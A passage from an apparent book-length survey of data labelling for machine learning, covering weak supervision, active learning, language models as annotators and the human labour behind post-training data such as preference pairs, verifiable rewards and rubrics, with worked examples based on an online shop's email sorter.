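The paper's claim that people built models 2.8 times faster seems to come from comparing 2.5 hours of writing functions with seven hours of labelling, which leaves out the time spent on instruction. Even with instruction counted, the functions did better than hand labelling in the same seven hours. But the marriage task suits rules, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Only about 8% of the examples were positive, so seven hours of labelling produced roughly 2,500 labels, of which about 200 were positive. Both averages were also far below the 54.2% achieved with the full set of hand labels.

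*TagRuler* (Choi, Evensen and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison using a tool that suggests labelling functions when the user highlights a few words, so the user doesn't have to write code. After just under 30 minutes of marking chemicals and diseases in medical text, a model trained on the tool's labels had an F-measure of 51.6%, compared with 36.3% for manual labelling. This is weaker evidence than the workshop, because the only user was one of the tool's developers and the manual labelling was simulated.

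### Google's version

In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for Google, where one product team alone looked after more than 100 classifiers. They tested it on content about a certain topic and content about a category of products.

| | Topic | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling functions | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled examples | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Hand-labelled development examples | 11,000 | 14,000 |
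| Gain in F-measure over training on the development examples | 17.5% | 5.2% |
| Hand labels needed to match the result | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |

The last row is hard to interpret for products, because 12,000 labels supposedly matched the functions, yet the 14,000 development labels gave a worse classifier than the functions did. The saving on products may have been small. The saving on topics was large, and one developer wrote the functions quickly.

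Much of the benefit came from knowledge that Google already had. The labelling functions used existing classifiers, a program that recognises names, and a database that supplied translations of keywords in ten languages. Some of these resources were too slow or expensive to run on every new item, but labelling functions only have to run on the training data. Bach and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the functions that relied on these slow or expensive resources, and found that including them raised the F-measure by 36% for topics and 68% for products. A company without resources like Google's can't expect the same results from a few keyword rules.

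Functions can also help when a task changes. When Google widened the product classifier's category to include accessories and parts, it had to check or discard all the old negative labels. The developer could write new functions and run them on all 6.5 million examples.

### Reading the report to label the scan

A labelling function can use different data from the finished model. It is very hard to write a rule that recognises fluid around the lungs from the pixels of an X-ray, but much easier to write one that recognises a radiologist's description of it. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) applied rules to radiologists' reports to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital for 14 findings.

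Their labeller first searches the report's summary for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then applies rules to the grammar of the sentence to decide whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, it combines all the mentions of a finding into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive.

In the second stage, the labeller checks for some phrases that express uncertainty before it looks for negation. Otherwise, a rule for "exclude" would mark "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative, when the phrase expresses uncertainty about a collapsed lung. On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the labeller had an overall F-measure of 96.9% for detecting mentions, 95.2% for negative ones and 84.8% for uncertain ones.

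A person still had to decide how to treat the uncertain labels. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, treating them as positive worked significantly better than treating them as negative. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" apparently tend to mean that it is the most likely explanation. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, treating them as negative seemed to work better, but the difference wasn't significant.

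Irvin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on these labels and tested it on 500 patients, using the majority opinion of five radiologists as the gold standard. They also compared the network with three other radiologists. It did better than all three on three of five findings, better than two of them on consolidation, and worse than all three on atelectasis. It was at least as accurate as the labels from the reports on every finding except atelectasis, where the comparison depended on how they scored the uncertain labels. The network probably averaged out some of the random errors in its training labels.

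Labelling the dataset's roughly 188,000 examinations once would cost about $750,000 if a physician paid $240 an hour spent one minute on each. The rules avoided most of this cost, but only because radiologists had already read every scan as part of their normal work. Irvin and colleagues still needed radiologists to label the reports and scans used for testing.

### Zhu's objection

Weak supervision usually also needs some correct labels, called validation labels, to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if people trained directly on those labels. They compared five weak-supervision methods, all using the same pretrained network, on eight English text datasets.

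Fine-tuning on the validation labels beat all five methods in almost every case. But the datasets' validation sets were large, so Zhu and colleagues also tried smaller ones. For most of the classification tasks, fine-tuning on 10 to 20 correct labels per category was enough to match one of the best weak-supervision methods. For a two-way sorter like the shop's, 10 per category would mean labelling 20 emails, which would take 10 minutes. Without any correct validation labels, none of the methods did noticeably better than the rules they had learned from.

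A project can also train on the rules' labels first and then fine-tune on the correct ones. This did about as well as more complicated methods. With 50 correct labels per category, though, the rules' labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The most useful correct labels were those that contradicted the rules, presumably because they exposed the rules' mistakes.

Pretraining explains much of this result. Snorkel's 2017 text experiments used networks with little or no pretraining, which needed far more labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that weak supervision may still be worthwhile in languages without a good pretrained model.

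In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that the datasets were too easy. They repeated the experiment and again found that fewer than 200 correct labels were enough on four of six old datasets. They then tried harder tasks, with more categories, rarer categories or specialised subjects. With 77 kinds of banking question or 31 kinds of product review, it took more than 1,000 correct labels to match a combination of rules and correct labels.

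The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. One thousand labels for 77 categories is only 13 per category, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. Producing those labels at half a minute each would take about eight hours. The banking task had 209 labelling functions, so writing them would save time only if each took less than about 2.4 minutes.

The number of correct labels needed to match the rules can also exaggerate the rules' benefit. For relations between chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues improved the rules with a neuroscience student's help, and that number rose from about 800 to 1,600. But at 803 labels, accuracy was already 77.8% with the rules and 77.3% without them. The rules helped much more at 100 labels, where accuracy was 62.5% with them and 50.4% without.

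The best case for rules was a task with very rare categories. A law student wrote functions to find eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service, where over 90% of sentences contain none. Given 200 correct labels, the average F-measure was 58% with the functions and 35% without. A random sample of 200 sentences would contain fewer than 20 unfair clauses, or about two of each kind. In the earlier comparisons of rule writing and labelling, rules also did best when positive examples were hard to find.

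### Functions written by language models

Language models can now also write the functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), first presented at a workshop in 2023, used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) prompts a model with some labelled sentences to write functions with at most 10 keywords or text patterns each. *DALL* (2026) lets people specify functions without code and combines them with active learning and a language model. A language model could also label every example directly, but a function costs almost nothing to run on another million examples, and people can read it.

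*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling functions written by language models often rely on shallow cues such as single words. The paper's system, EXPONA, uses a language model to write keyword functions but adds two other types. The first type is simple classifiers that are each trained on part of a small labelled set and give a label only when they are confident. The second uses a pretrained model to compare meanings. EXPONA then discards functions that seem inaccurate or redundant.

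On 11 text datasets, EXPONA labelled 98.9% of the examples on average, compared with 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier methods of generating labelling functions automatically. The F-measure was 9% to 87% higher for its labels and 3% to 46% higher for models trained on them. Zhu's objection still applies, because EXPONA also needs a small set of correct labels, which a project could use to fine-tune a pretrained model instead.

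### Exact rules and simulators

The rules described so far are only usually right. In some fields, people know rules that are always right, and a program can use them to produce any number of correct labels.

AlphaGeometry, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2024, learned to solve geometry problems this way. A program generated random diagrams of points, lines and circles. A symbolic engine then applied the rules of geometry to each diagram until it could deduce nothing new. For each conclusion, the program worked backwards to find which parts of the diagram the proof needed. The result was a theorem with a complete proof.

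Some proofs needed a point that wasn't in the theorem. Thinking of such a point is often the hard part of an olympiad problem, because the choices are endless. The program treated these points as steps in the proof, so a language model could learn when to add them. After training on about 100 million generated theorems, the model proposed new points whenever the engine couldn't get any further. The model and engine together solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. General language models have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language.

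Unless the program has mistakes, the generated proofs contain no label noise, because every step follows from the previous ones by a valid rule. Unlike arguments from Cyc's usually-true rules, they don't become less certain as they get longer. People had to supply the rules of deduction but no example proofs. Engines like this can also check a model's answers, which makes them useful for the verifiable rewards discussed later.

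A simulator produces exact labels because it creates each example from the answer, as the program behind the CLEVR pictures did. A program that draws a street scene can record which object each pixel came from, so nobody has to label the pixels by hand.

The labels are correct for the simulated scene, but the scene may not resemble a real one. If the simulator's designers left out wet roads or people carrying umbrellas, the network won't learn about them, however many scenes it is trained on. Random theorems have a similar weakness, since few look like problems a person would set.

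For many tasks, nobody knows the exact rules. The shop could write templates such as "my [product] still hasn't arrived" and generate a million correctly labelled complaints. But these would include only the kinds of complaint the templates' author had thought of, so a model trained on them might still miss a polite email that mentions a necklace ordered over a week ago.

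## Choosing which examples to label, and having models label the rest

The shop's inbox may already contain an email like the polite one about the necklace, but an annotator who picks emails at random could read hundreds before finding it. In active learning, the model chooses which examples people label next. Ngai and Yarowsky's annotators worked this way when they marked noun phrases.

### The active learning loop

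The usual version, as Settles (2009) describes it in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Score every example in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Have people label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the labelled examples and return to step 1.

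The simplest score is the model's uncertainty. If the sorter gives one email a 97% probability of being a complaint and another 52%, the annotator labels the second.

Another method trains several models, called a committee, and looks for examples on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement is vote entropy:

vote entropy = −Σ (V/C) ln(V/C)

C is the number of models, and V is the number that vote for a given label. The sum covers all the labels that receive votes. Suppose three of the shop's five models call an email a complaint and two call it "other". The vote entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.673. A split of four to one gives 0.500, and a unanimous vote gives 0, so the annotator gets the three-to-two email first. Settles reports that committees of two or three models can work well.

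In one of Settles's examples, a logistic regression has to separate two overlapping groups of points. It classified 70% of the other points correctly after training on 30 labelled points chosen at random, and 90% after training on 30 chosen because the model was uncertain about them. Most of the random points lay far from the boundary between the groups, so they gave little information about its position. The gain was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with uncertainty and 73% with random choice.

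Choosing the most uncertain examples can also select unusual ones. The sorter may be uncertain about an email in a language that no other customer uses, but labelling that email would do little to help it sort the rest of the inbox. One remedy is to multiply each example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Other methods choose examples that differ from those people have already labelled.

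### Finding rare cases

Active learning is especially useful when a project needs examples of something rare. For *Op-Fed*, Kanganis and Keith (2025) wanted sentences in which members of the committee that sets US interest rates took a side on raising or lowering them. They found only 15 in a random sample of 200 sentences from the committee's transcripts. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognise opinions of any kind, and used its uncertainty to choose seven batches of 150 sentences to label.

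The finished dataset had 1,044 sentences, of which 141 took a side. At the rate in the random sample, finding that many would have meant labelling about 1,880 sentences. Three people labelled each sentence, each taking an average of 50 seconds, so active learning saved roughly 35 hours of their combined time.

The annotators agreed less with each new batch, probably because sentences that are hard for the network are often hard for people too. The dataset also no longer resembles the transcripts. Opinions make up 52% of it, compared with 24.5% of the random sample. So a project that chooses its training examples this way still needs a random sample to measure how accurate the model will be in use.

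In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight active learning methods with random choice on datasets where some categories were much rarer than others. They averaged accuracy over the categories, so rare ones counted as much as common ones. On images of tissue, labelling the 10% of the pool that the model was least confident about gave an accuracy of 56.5%, while labelling a random 20% gave 49.1%. But on a dataset of questions to be sorted by type, three of the eight methods did worse than random choice when 10% of the pool was labelled, and teams usually have to commit to one method before they can find out whether it works.

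*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) also reports that active learning typically beats choosing examples at random when the task is to mark regions in images, even if one class is very rare. Active learning becomes less efficient under strong label shift, when the proportions of the classes change between datasets.

### When random choice does as well

Active learning has done much worse at choosing sentences for translation. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, fine-tuned three pretrained models to translate English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. They tried six methods of choosing 100 sentences, which made 54 combinations of method, model and language. Active learning beat random choice in only seven, by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Two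 or three of the 54 could be expected to pass their significance test by luck. The result is disappointing because specialist translation can cost up to $5 a sentence.

To find out why, Flores and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 different random sets of 100 sentences. The results varied a lot, but measures of the sentences' uncertainty and diversity together explained only about 5% to 15% of the variation. Training order mattered more than the choice of sentences. The models also improved more from sentences they could already translate fairly well than from the hard ones that active learning tends to choose. This fits the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which easy examples are more useful when data is scarce, although the theory was about classification.

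*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing which pairs of chatbot answers to compare.

People who have used active learning are more positive. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor. Sixty-three respondents had used active learning. Respondents described 33 recent projects with human annotators, and for 28 of them they would use the method again. The main reasons for not using it were a lack of expertise (49%) and the expected work of setting it up (37%). The survey probably overstates how common active learning is, because the organisers emailed 601 people who had written papers about it.

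Some respondents also found it hard to estimate the savings in advance. The only sure way to measure them is to label a random set of the same size for comparison, which requires the extra labelling the project hoped to avoid.

### Training on the model's own predictions

Active learning has people label the examples that a model predicts with low confidence. Pseudo-labelling makes use of the other examples by training a model on a few labels, then using its confident predictions as labels for the next round of training. The ImageNet experiment in *Big Self-Supervised Models* included a similar step.

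A correct pseudo-label can help by connecting familiar words with unfamiliar ones. Suppose the sorter labels "my parcel still hasn't arrived, and the courier won't answer" as a complaint with high confidence, because it has learned to associate "still" and "parcel" with complaints. Training on that email also raises the weight of "courier", which may help the sorter classify a later email that contains "courier" but none of the familiar words.

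An incorrect pseudo-label strengthens the mistake that produced it. Suppose the sorter has learned to associate "thank" with ordinary messages, and it gives a polite complaint a score of −3, which means a 4.7% probability of being a complaint. If the shop accepts every prediction with at least 95% confidence, this email gets the label "other", and training lowers the weight of "thank" a little further. Another polite complaint had a score of −2.8, or 5.7%, and just missed the cut-off. The lower weight reduces its score too, so it may get the wrong label in the next round, and training on it would lower the weight again.

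An annotator who read the first email would have labelled it a complaint. The error would then have been 0.953 instead of −0.047, so the correction would have been about 20 times as large and in the opposite direction. But active learning based on uncertainty would never have selected that email, because the model was confident about it. Labelling some random emails as well gives the shop a chance to notice such mistakes.

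A second model can sometimes prevent labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues multiply the probabilities from a large pretrained model and a smaller one trained on the project's own labels, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the large model gives an email a 90% probability of being a complaint. If the smaller model gives it 80%, the combined probability is 97%. If the smaller model gives it 20%, the combined probability is 69%, and the email is a candidate for human labelling. For confident cases, the program uses the large model's label.

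The table shows accuracy averaged over the categories, with human labels for 10% of the pool in the last two columns.

| Task | Large model's labels alone | Random human labels | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of everyday objects and animals | 80.2% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Questions sorted by type | 39.8% | 83.4% | 92.6% |
| Images of tissue | 16.1% | 46.9% | 58.1% |

The large model's labels were better than a random set of human labels for ordinary photographs, but nearly useless for images of tissue. The combined method did well on these three tasks without anyone knowing beforehand which source of labels to trust.

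### Language models as annotators

A language model can label a whole collection from written instructions, with no training on the task. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT agreed with trained annotators more often than crowd workers did on several text-labelling tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on language-model labels.

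Researchers collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of political parties and used a language model to select 25,974 about immigration, at a cost of $6.14. The task was to find comments hostile to immigrants. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the selected comments for $416, and GPT-5.2, since overtaken by newer models, labelled all 25,974 for $28.

Hakimi and colleagues set aside 1,200 of the human-labelled comments for testing and deciding when to stop training. They fine-tuned four small pretrained networks on various sets of the remaining labels. The table gives the costs reported in the paper and F-measures averaged over the two categories.

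| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| 530 human, chosen by uncertainty | $44 | 70.3% | 70.6% | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 72.6% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 76.0% | 73.6% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 77.1% | 75.9% | 75.2% | 71.8% |

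For the same number of comments, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowd's. The model's low price made it possible to label many more comments, which improved three of the four networks but made the fourth worse.

The price gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The $316 comes from dividing the total cost evenly among the 5,000 comments, but several people labelled each of the 1,200 comments set aside, while only one person labelled each training comment. If every judgement cost the same, the 3,800 training labels cost about $190, which is still nearly seven times the price of all GPT-5.2's labels.

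Active learning helped little. Choosing examples by uncertainty did slightly better than choosing at random in most comparisons, but none of the four methods tested was reliably better. This is probably because Hakimi and colleagues had already filtered the pool to comments about immigration and deliberately included more that a model had classified as hostile, which left few rare cases to search for. The 530 human labels cost more than GPT-5.2's full set and, even with the best selection, gave worse results on three of the four networks.

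The wording of the instructions affected both human annotators and models. In a trial where annotators answered a single question about hostility, their agreement was only 0.175 on a version of kappa. Hakimi and colleagues then split the task into two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The share of comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile fell from 30.2% with one question to 21.8% with two, partly because the model counted less criticism of policy as hostility to people.

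### When a model costs almost as much as the crowd

Labels from models sometimes cost more than this. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) compared four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to record what the reviewer was judging in each sentence, such as the food or the service, and whether the judgement was positive. The harder task also required marking the exact words that name the thing judged.

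Three opinions from crowd workers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per sentence, over 300 times what Hakimi and colleagues paid per comment for the ordinary GPT-5.2. The Pro version is much more expensive, and the estimate allowed about 10,000 tokens per sentence. Long prompts and repeated runs can use that many, and the labelling method in this study put 30 worked examples in the prompt and ran it five times.

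Gemma 3 27B labelled the sentences for at most an estimated $0.0025 each. It is smaller than GPT-5.2 Pro, which nobody tested on these sentences, and anyone can run it on their own hardware. The table shows how well a fine-tuned language model did after training on each set of labels. The agreement figures are for the harder task.

| Source of labels | Agreement | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
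| Crowd workers | 32% | 85.6% | 65.5% |
| Students | 51% | 85.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 90% | 84.9% | 66.2% |
| One expert | not applicable | 86.4% | 71.5% |

Who made the labels hardly mattered on the easier task, but on the harder one the expert's labels led to scores six points higher than the crowd's. Some of this advantage may come from knowing the project's conventions, because the expert had helped check the original dataset and revised existing labels instead of starting from scratch.

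Gemma's 90% agreement is among five runs of the same model, which can all make the same mistake if the model misunderstands an instruction. Two students misunderstood the instructions and marked a category as neutral whenever a review didn't mention it. Comparing their labels with other students' exposed the mistake, which might have gone unnoticed if Gemma had made it in all five runs.

### Boxes drawn by vision models

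The largest price gap between human and automatic labelling is for drawing boxes around objects. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues gave vision models a list of categories and had them draw the boxes for four well-known datasets. People had originally drawn 3.4 million boxes for these images. At 7 seconds each, that would take about 6,700 hours, and a labelling service would charge $124,000. The fastest suitable model took 1.3 hours on a rented processor and cost $1.18, about one hundred-thousandth of the labelling service's price.

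Griffin and colleagues then used the automatic boxes to train small detectors that are fast enough for a robot or a camera. The table shows the smallest detector's mean average precision, a score that rises as the detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps enough with the human-drawn box.

| Dataset | Categories | Human boxes | Automatic boxes |
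|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, web photographs | 20 | 75.6% | 71.8% |
| COCO, everyday scenes | 80 | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| BDD, views from a car | 10 | 43.4% | 29.8% |
| LVIS, everyday scenes in fine detail | 1,203 | 8.7% | 6.4% |

A somewhat larger detector can easily make up the loss of about four points on the first two datasets. One trained on automatic boxes scored 53.8% on COCO, higher than the smallest detector trained on human boxes.

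The method failed on the driving scenes, which look unlike most of the images the labelling models had learned from. At a setting that worked well elsewhere, one of these models found only a quarter of the boxes people had drawn. For people riding bicycles or motorcycles, the detector scored 31% with human boxes and at most 4% with automatic ones. On LVIS, the detector did badly even with human boxes, because many of the categories are very rare. But it did much worse with automatic boxes on some common things, such as bananas, where it scored 51% with human boxes and 10% with automatic ones.

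Keeping only the highest-confidence boxes produced the worst detectors on every dataset, even though those boxes were the most accurate. A detector treats anything without a box as background, so each missing box trains it to ignore an object. An email sorter avoids this problem because emails with doubtful labels can be left out of its training data.

The $1.18 also leaves out some human work. The labelling models had learned from images that people had annotated. Griffin and colleagues trained detectors with 445 combinations of models and settings, and needed human-drawn boxes to see which worked best.

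### Mistakes that more labels can't fix

A classifier can learn the biases of the model that labelled its training data. Every language model and prompt that Hakimi and colleagues tried labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. More labels from the same model would repeat this error. The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 90% in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A team that asks people to check only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss more errors with a classifier trained on model labels.

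Using one model for both labelling and prediction can make its labels look better than they are. In a test by Donhauser and colleagues, Gemma scored 65.6% on the harder task when its prompt included examples it had labelled itself, and 63.4% when the expert had labelled them. The other three models all scored higher with the expert's labels. If the shop used the same language model to label its training emails and its test emails, any mistakes that the two sets of labels shared would count as correct answers.

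People don't always agree on the right label for a comment. One comment in the TikTok study reads, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji that suggests sarcasm and the word "Leitkultur", a political term for a dominant culture that immigrants should adopt. The writer may be mocking that idea or mocking tolerance. A model can label the comment for a tenth of a cent, but someone still has to decide what the categories mean and how to handle cases like this.

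Specialised judgements are also hard to check without specialists. Kanganis and Keith tested four language models on whether a committee member favoured higher or lower interest rates. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, was right 61% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 59%. The three economics students who labelled the sentences scored between 79% and 89%, although these scores are inflated because the students' own votes helped to decide the correct answers. Newer language models may well do better, but finding out requires labels from people who understand monetary policy.

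Even the TikTok study, where the model's labels did well, needed a sample labelled by people. Labelling the 1,200 comments set aside took about 4,350 human judgements, more than the 3,800 used for the training labels.

### Correcting the model's labels

When a model labels the examples, people can review only the labels most likely to be wrong. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, had GPT-4o label examples and then estimate the probability that each label was wrong. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier trained on human labels got 88.7% right, and one trained on GPT-4o's labels got 81.6%. Replacing the most doubtful 11.5% of GPT-4o's labels with human ones raised the second classifier's accuracy to 85.6%, and also changing how the training error was calculated raised it to 88.0%. For detecting irony in tweets, people had to review about a third of the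 labels. The researchers set these shares equal to GPT-4o's actual error rates, which a new project wouldn't know. In other tests, a different model was usually better than GPT-4o at spotting GPT-4o's mistakes.

A small random sample can also correct a total, even when most of the individual mistakes stay in the data. Suppose a model labels 10,000 of the shop's emails, 30% of them as complaints. An employee then labels a random 400 of these emails. In this sample, the model wrongly labelled 40 emails as complaints and missed 12 real ones, so it counted 28 too many, or 7% of the sample. Subtracting 7% from 30% gives a corrected share of 23%.

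The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With the 400 human labels alone, the margin would be 4.1 points, and the shop would need about 570 labels to match the corrected estimate. The benefit grows with the model's accuracy. This model was wrong on 13% of the sample. If it were wrong on 4%, the corrected estimate would be as precise as one based on roughly 1,800 human labels alone.

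The sample doesn't have to give every email the same chance of review. The general formula is:

corrected share = (1/N) Σ [m + (h − m) × r/π]

N is the number of emails. For each email, m is the model's label and h is the human one, with 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else, while r is 1 if a person reviewed the email and 0 if not, and π is the probability that it would be chosen for review. If the shop reviews half of the suspicious emails and one in 50 of the others, each mistake found among the suspicious emails counts twice and each one found among the others counts 50 times. Lin and colleagues apply the same formula to the training error, replacing h with the error on the human label and m with the error on the model's label.

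Very small values of π make the result unstable, because a single mistake can count hundreds of times. When Lin and colleagues used a rule that produced such values, accuracy at recognising makes of car fell to 11.5%, compared with 86% for their other rules. The correction is also unreliable if π is zero. For example, if the shop reviews only suspicious emails, it will never count the polite complaints that the model confidently labelled "other".

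## What people are still paid to label for large language models

A chat model can label the shop's emails from written instructions only because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so it might follow one customer's complaint with another complaint. Post-training then teaches it to behave like an assistant. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but people have to write or judge some of it.

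### Answers to imitate and answers to compare

The simplest kind of training data that people write is a demonstration, a prompt paired with a good answer. If the prompt is an email about a late necklace, an annotator might write a reply that apologises, says where the parcel is and offers a refund. The model then learns to predict the words of that reply. A demonstration doesn't show the model what is wrong with a worse answer.

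For a preference pair, the model writes two replies and an annotator marks the better one. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write its training error like this:

error = −ln σ(βΔ)

Δ = ln(better reply, now / before) − ln(worse reply, now / before)

"Now" is the probability that the model gives a reply during DPO, and "before" is the probability just before DPO starts. σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so Δ is 0 and the error is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, Δ rises to 1.39 and the error falls to 0.626.

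OpenAI used demonstrations and comparisons to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that about 40 contractors did the work. They wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000, four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. A second model learned to predict the rankings and then scored answers to another 31,000 prompts, so people didn't have to judge those. Annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many.

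### Rewards computed by a program

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, such as by comparing a model's final number in a mathematics problem with the correct one. This check provides a training signal, called a verifiable reward, without a person having to judge the answer.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training material for them. They describe this material as tasks and environments. An environment is what the model works in, such as a copy of a program's files and the tools to edit them. A task is a prompt with a grader. Training on a bug fix works roughly like this:

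1. An engineer takes a program with a known bug, prepares a copy for the model and describes the bug in a prompt.
2. The engineer supplies tests. Some fail now and should pass once the bug is gone. Others already pass and should go on passing.
3. The model attempts the task 64 times without seeing the tests.
4. A program runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise.
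5. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
6. Gradient descent makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every result in step 5 is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% to 3% of the time. A group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success if the success rate is 2%, but only a 6% chance if it is 0.1%. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, so people have to keep writing harder ones. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

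People's work shifts from judging answers to writing tasks and graders. If a developer uses the bug-fix task in five training runs, its tests grade 320 attempts. Paying a programmer $60 an hour to grade them instead, at ten minutes each, would cost $3,200. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, which works out to $0.63 to $6.25 per attempt. Grading more attempts takes only a little computing.

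The environment can cost much more than the task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. If 300 tasks use the $300,000 copy, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that laboratories should be willing to pay this much. They expected an attempt to take about 500,000 tokens before long, and a leading model cost $15 per million tokens. Sixty-four attempts would then cost $480, and five runs of that size $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to save money on a task if a poor one wastes that much computing. Mechanize, which published the article, was hiring engineers to build such tasks, so it had an interest in high prices. The article predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand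 dollars per task within about a year. The range Barber and Denain gave some months later was mostly lower.

### Rubrics for work without one right answer

Tests work less well when a good result is partly a matter of judgement. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data companies, compares two office tasks. In the first, a model enters invoices in an expenses system, and a program can check the amounts and dates. In the second, a manager says only that they want to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks the model to arrange it. The model has to search messages and a calendar to find out whom and when. The supplier has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to the model's actions and reset after every attempt. A program can confirm that an email was sent, but that doesn't show whether the trip is sensible.

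For such tasks, experts write a rubric, a list of conditions that a good result should meet. A language model often does the marking. Under the shop's rubric, a reply might earn three points for stating correctly where the parcel is, two for offering a refund and one for apologising. A reply that apologises and gives the right location but offers no refund gets four points out of six. The expert writes the conditions once, and the model can apply them to thousands of replies, though it may misjudge some.

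Some tasks have 40 or 50 conditions, and a few have over 100, according to 硅星人Pro. The Chinese supplier UniPat has 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases that average about 22 conditions each, or roughly 70,000 in total.

硅星人Pro also reports that a record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a record of every step in a workplace task for about 10,000 yuan ($1,480). One training team said that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to make a model quite capable in some specialised fields. At the price of the application records, 10,000 examples would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

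### Human and synthetic pairs for the same money

Language models can also produce preference pairs. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy pairs from people or generate them with a model. They trained three small pretrained models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing Reddit posts.

For the synthetic pairs, a model with 8 billion weights generated user requests and two answers to each. A larger model compared the two answers 32 times, in random order, and the answer it chose more often was labelled the better one. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization, and about 99% of that went to the comparisons. The researchers put the price of a human pair at $1.30. The table shows roughly how many pairs each budget buys.

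| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

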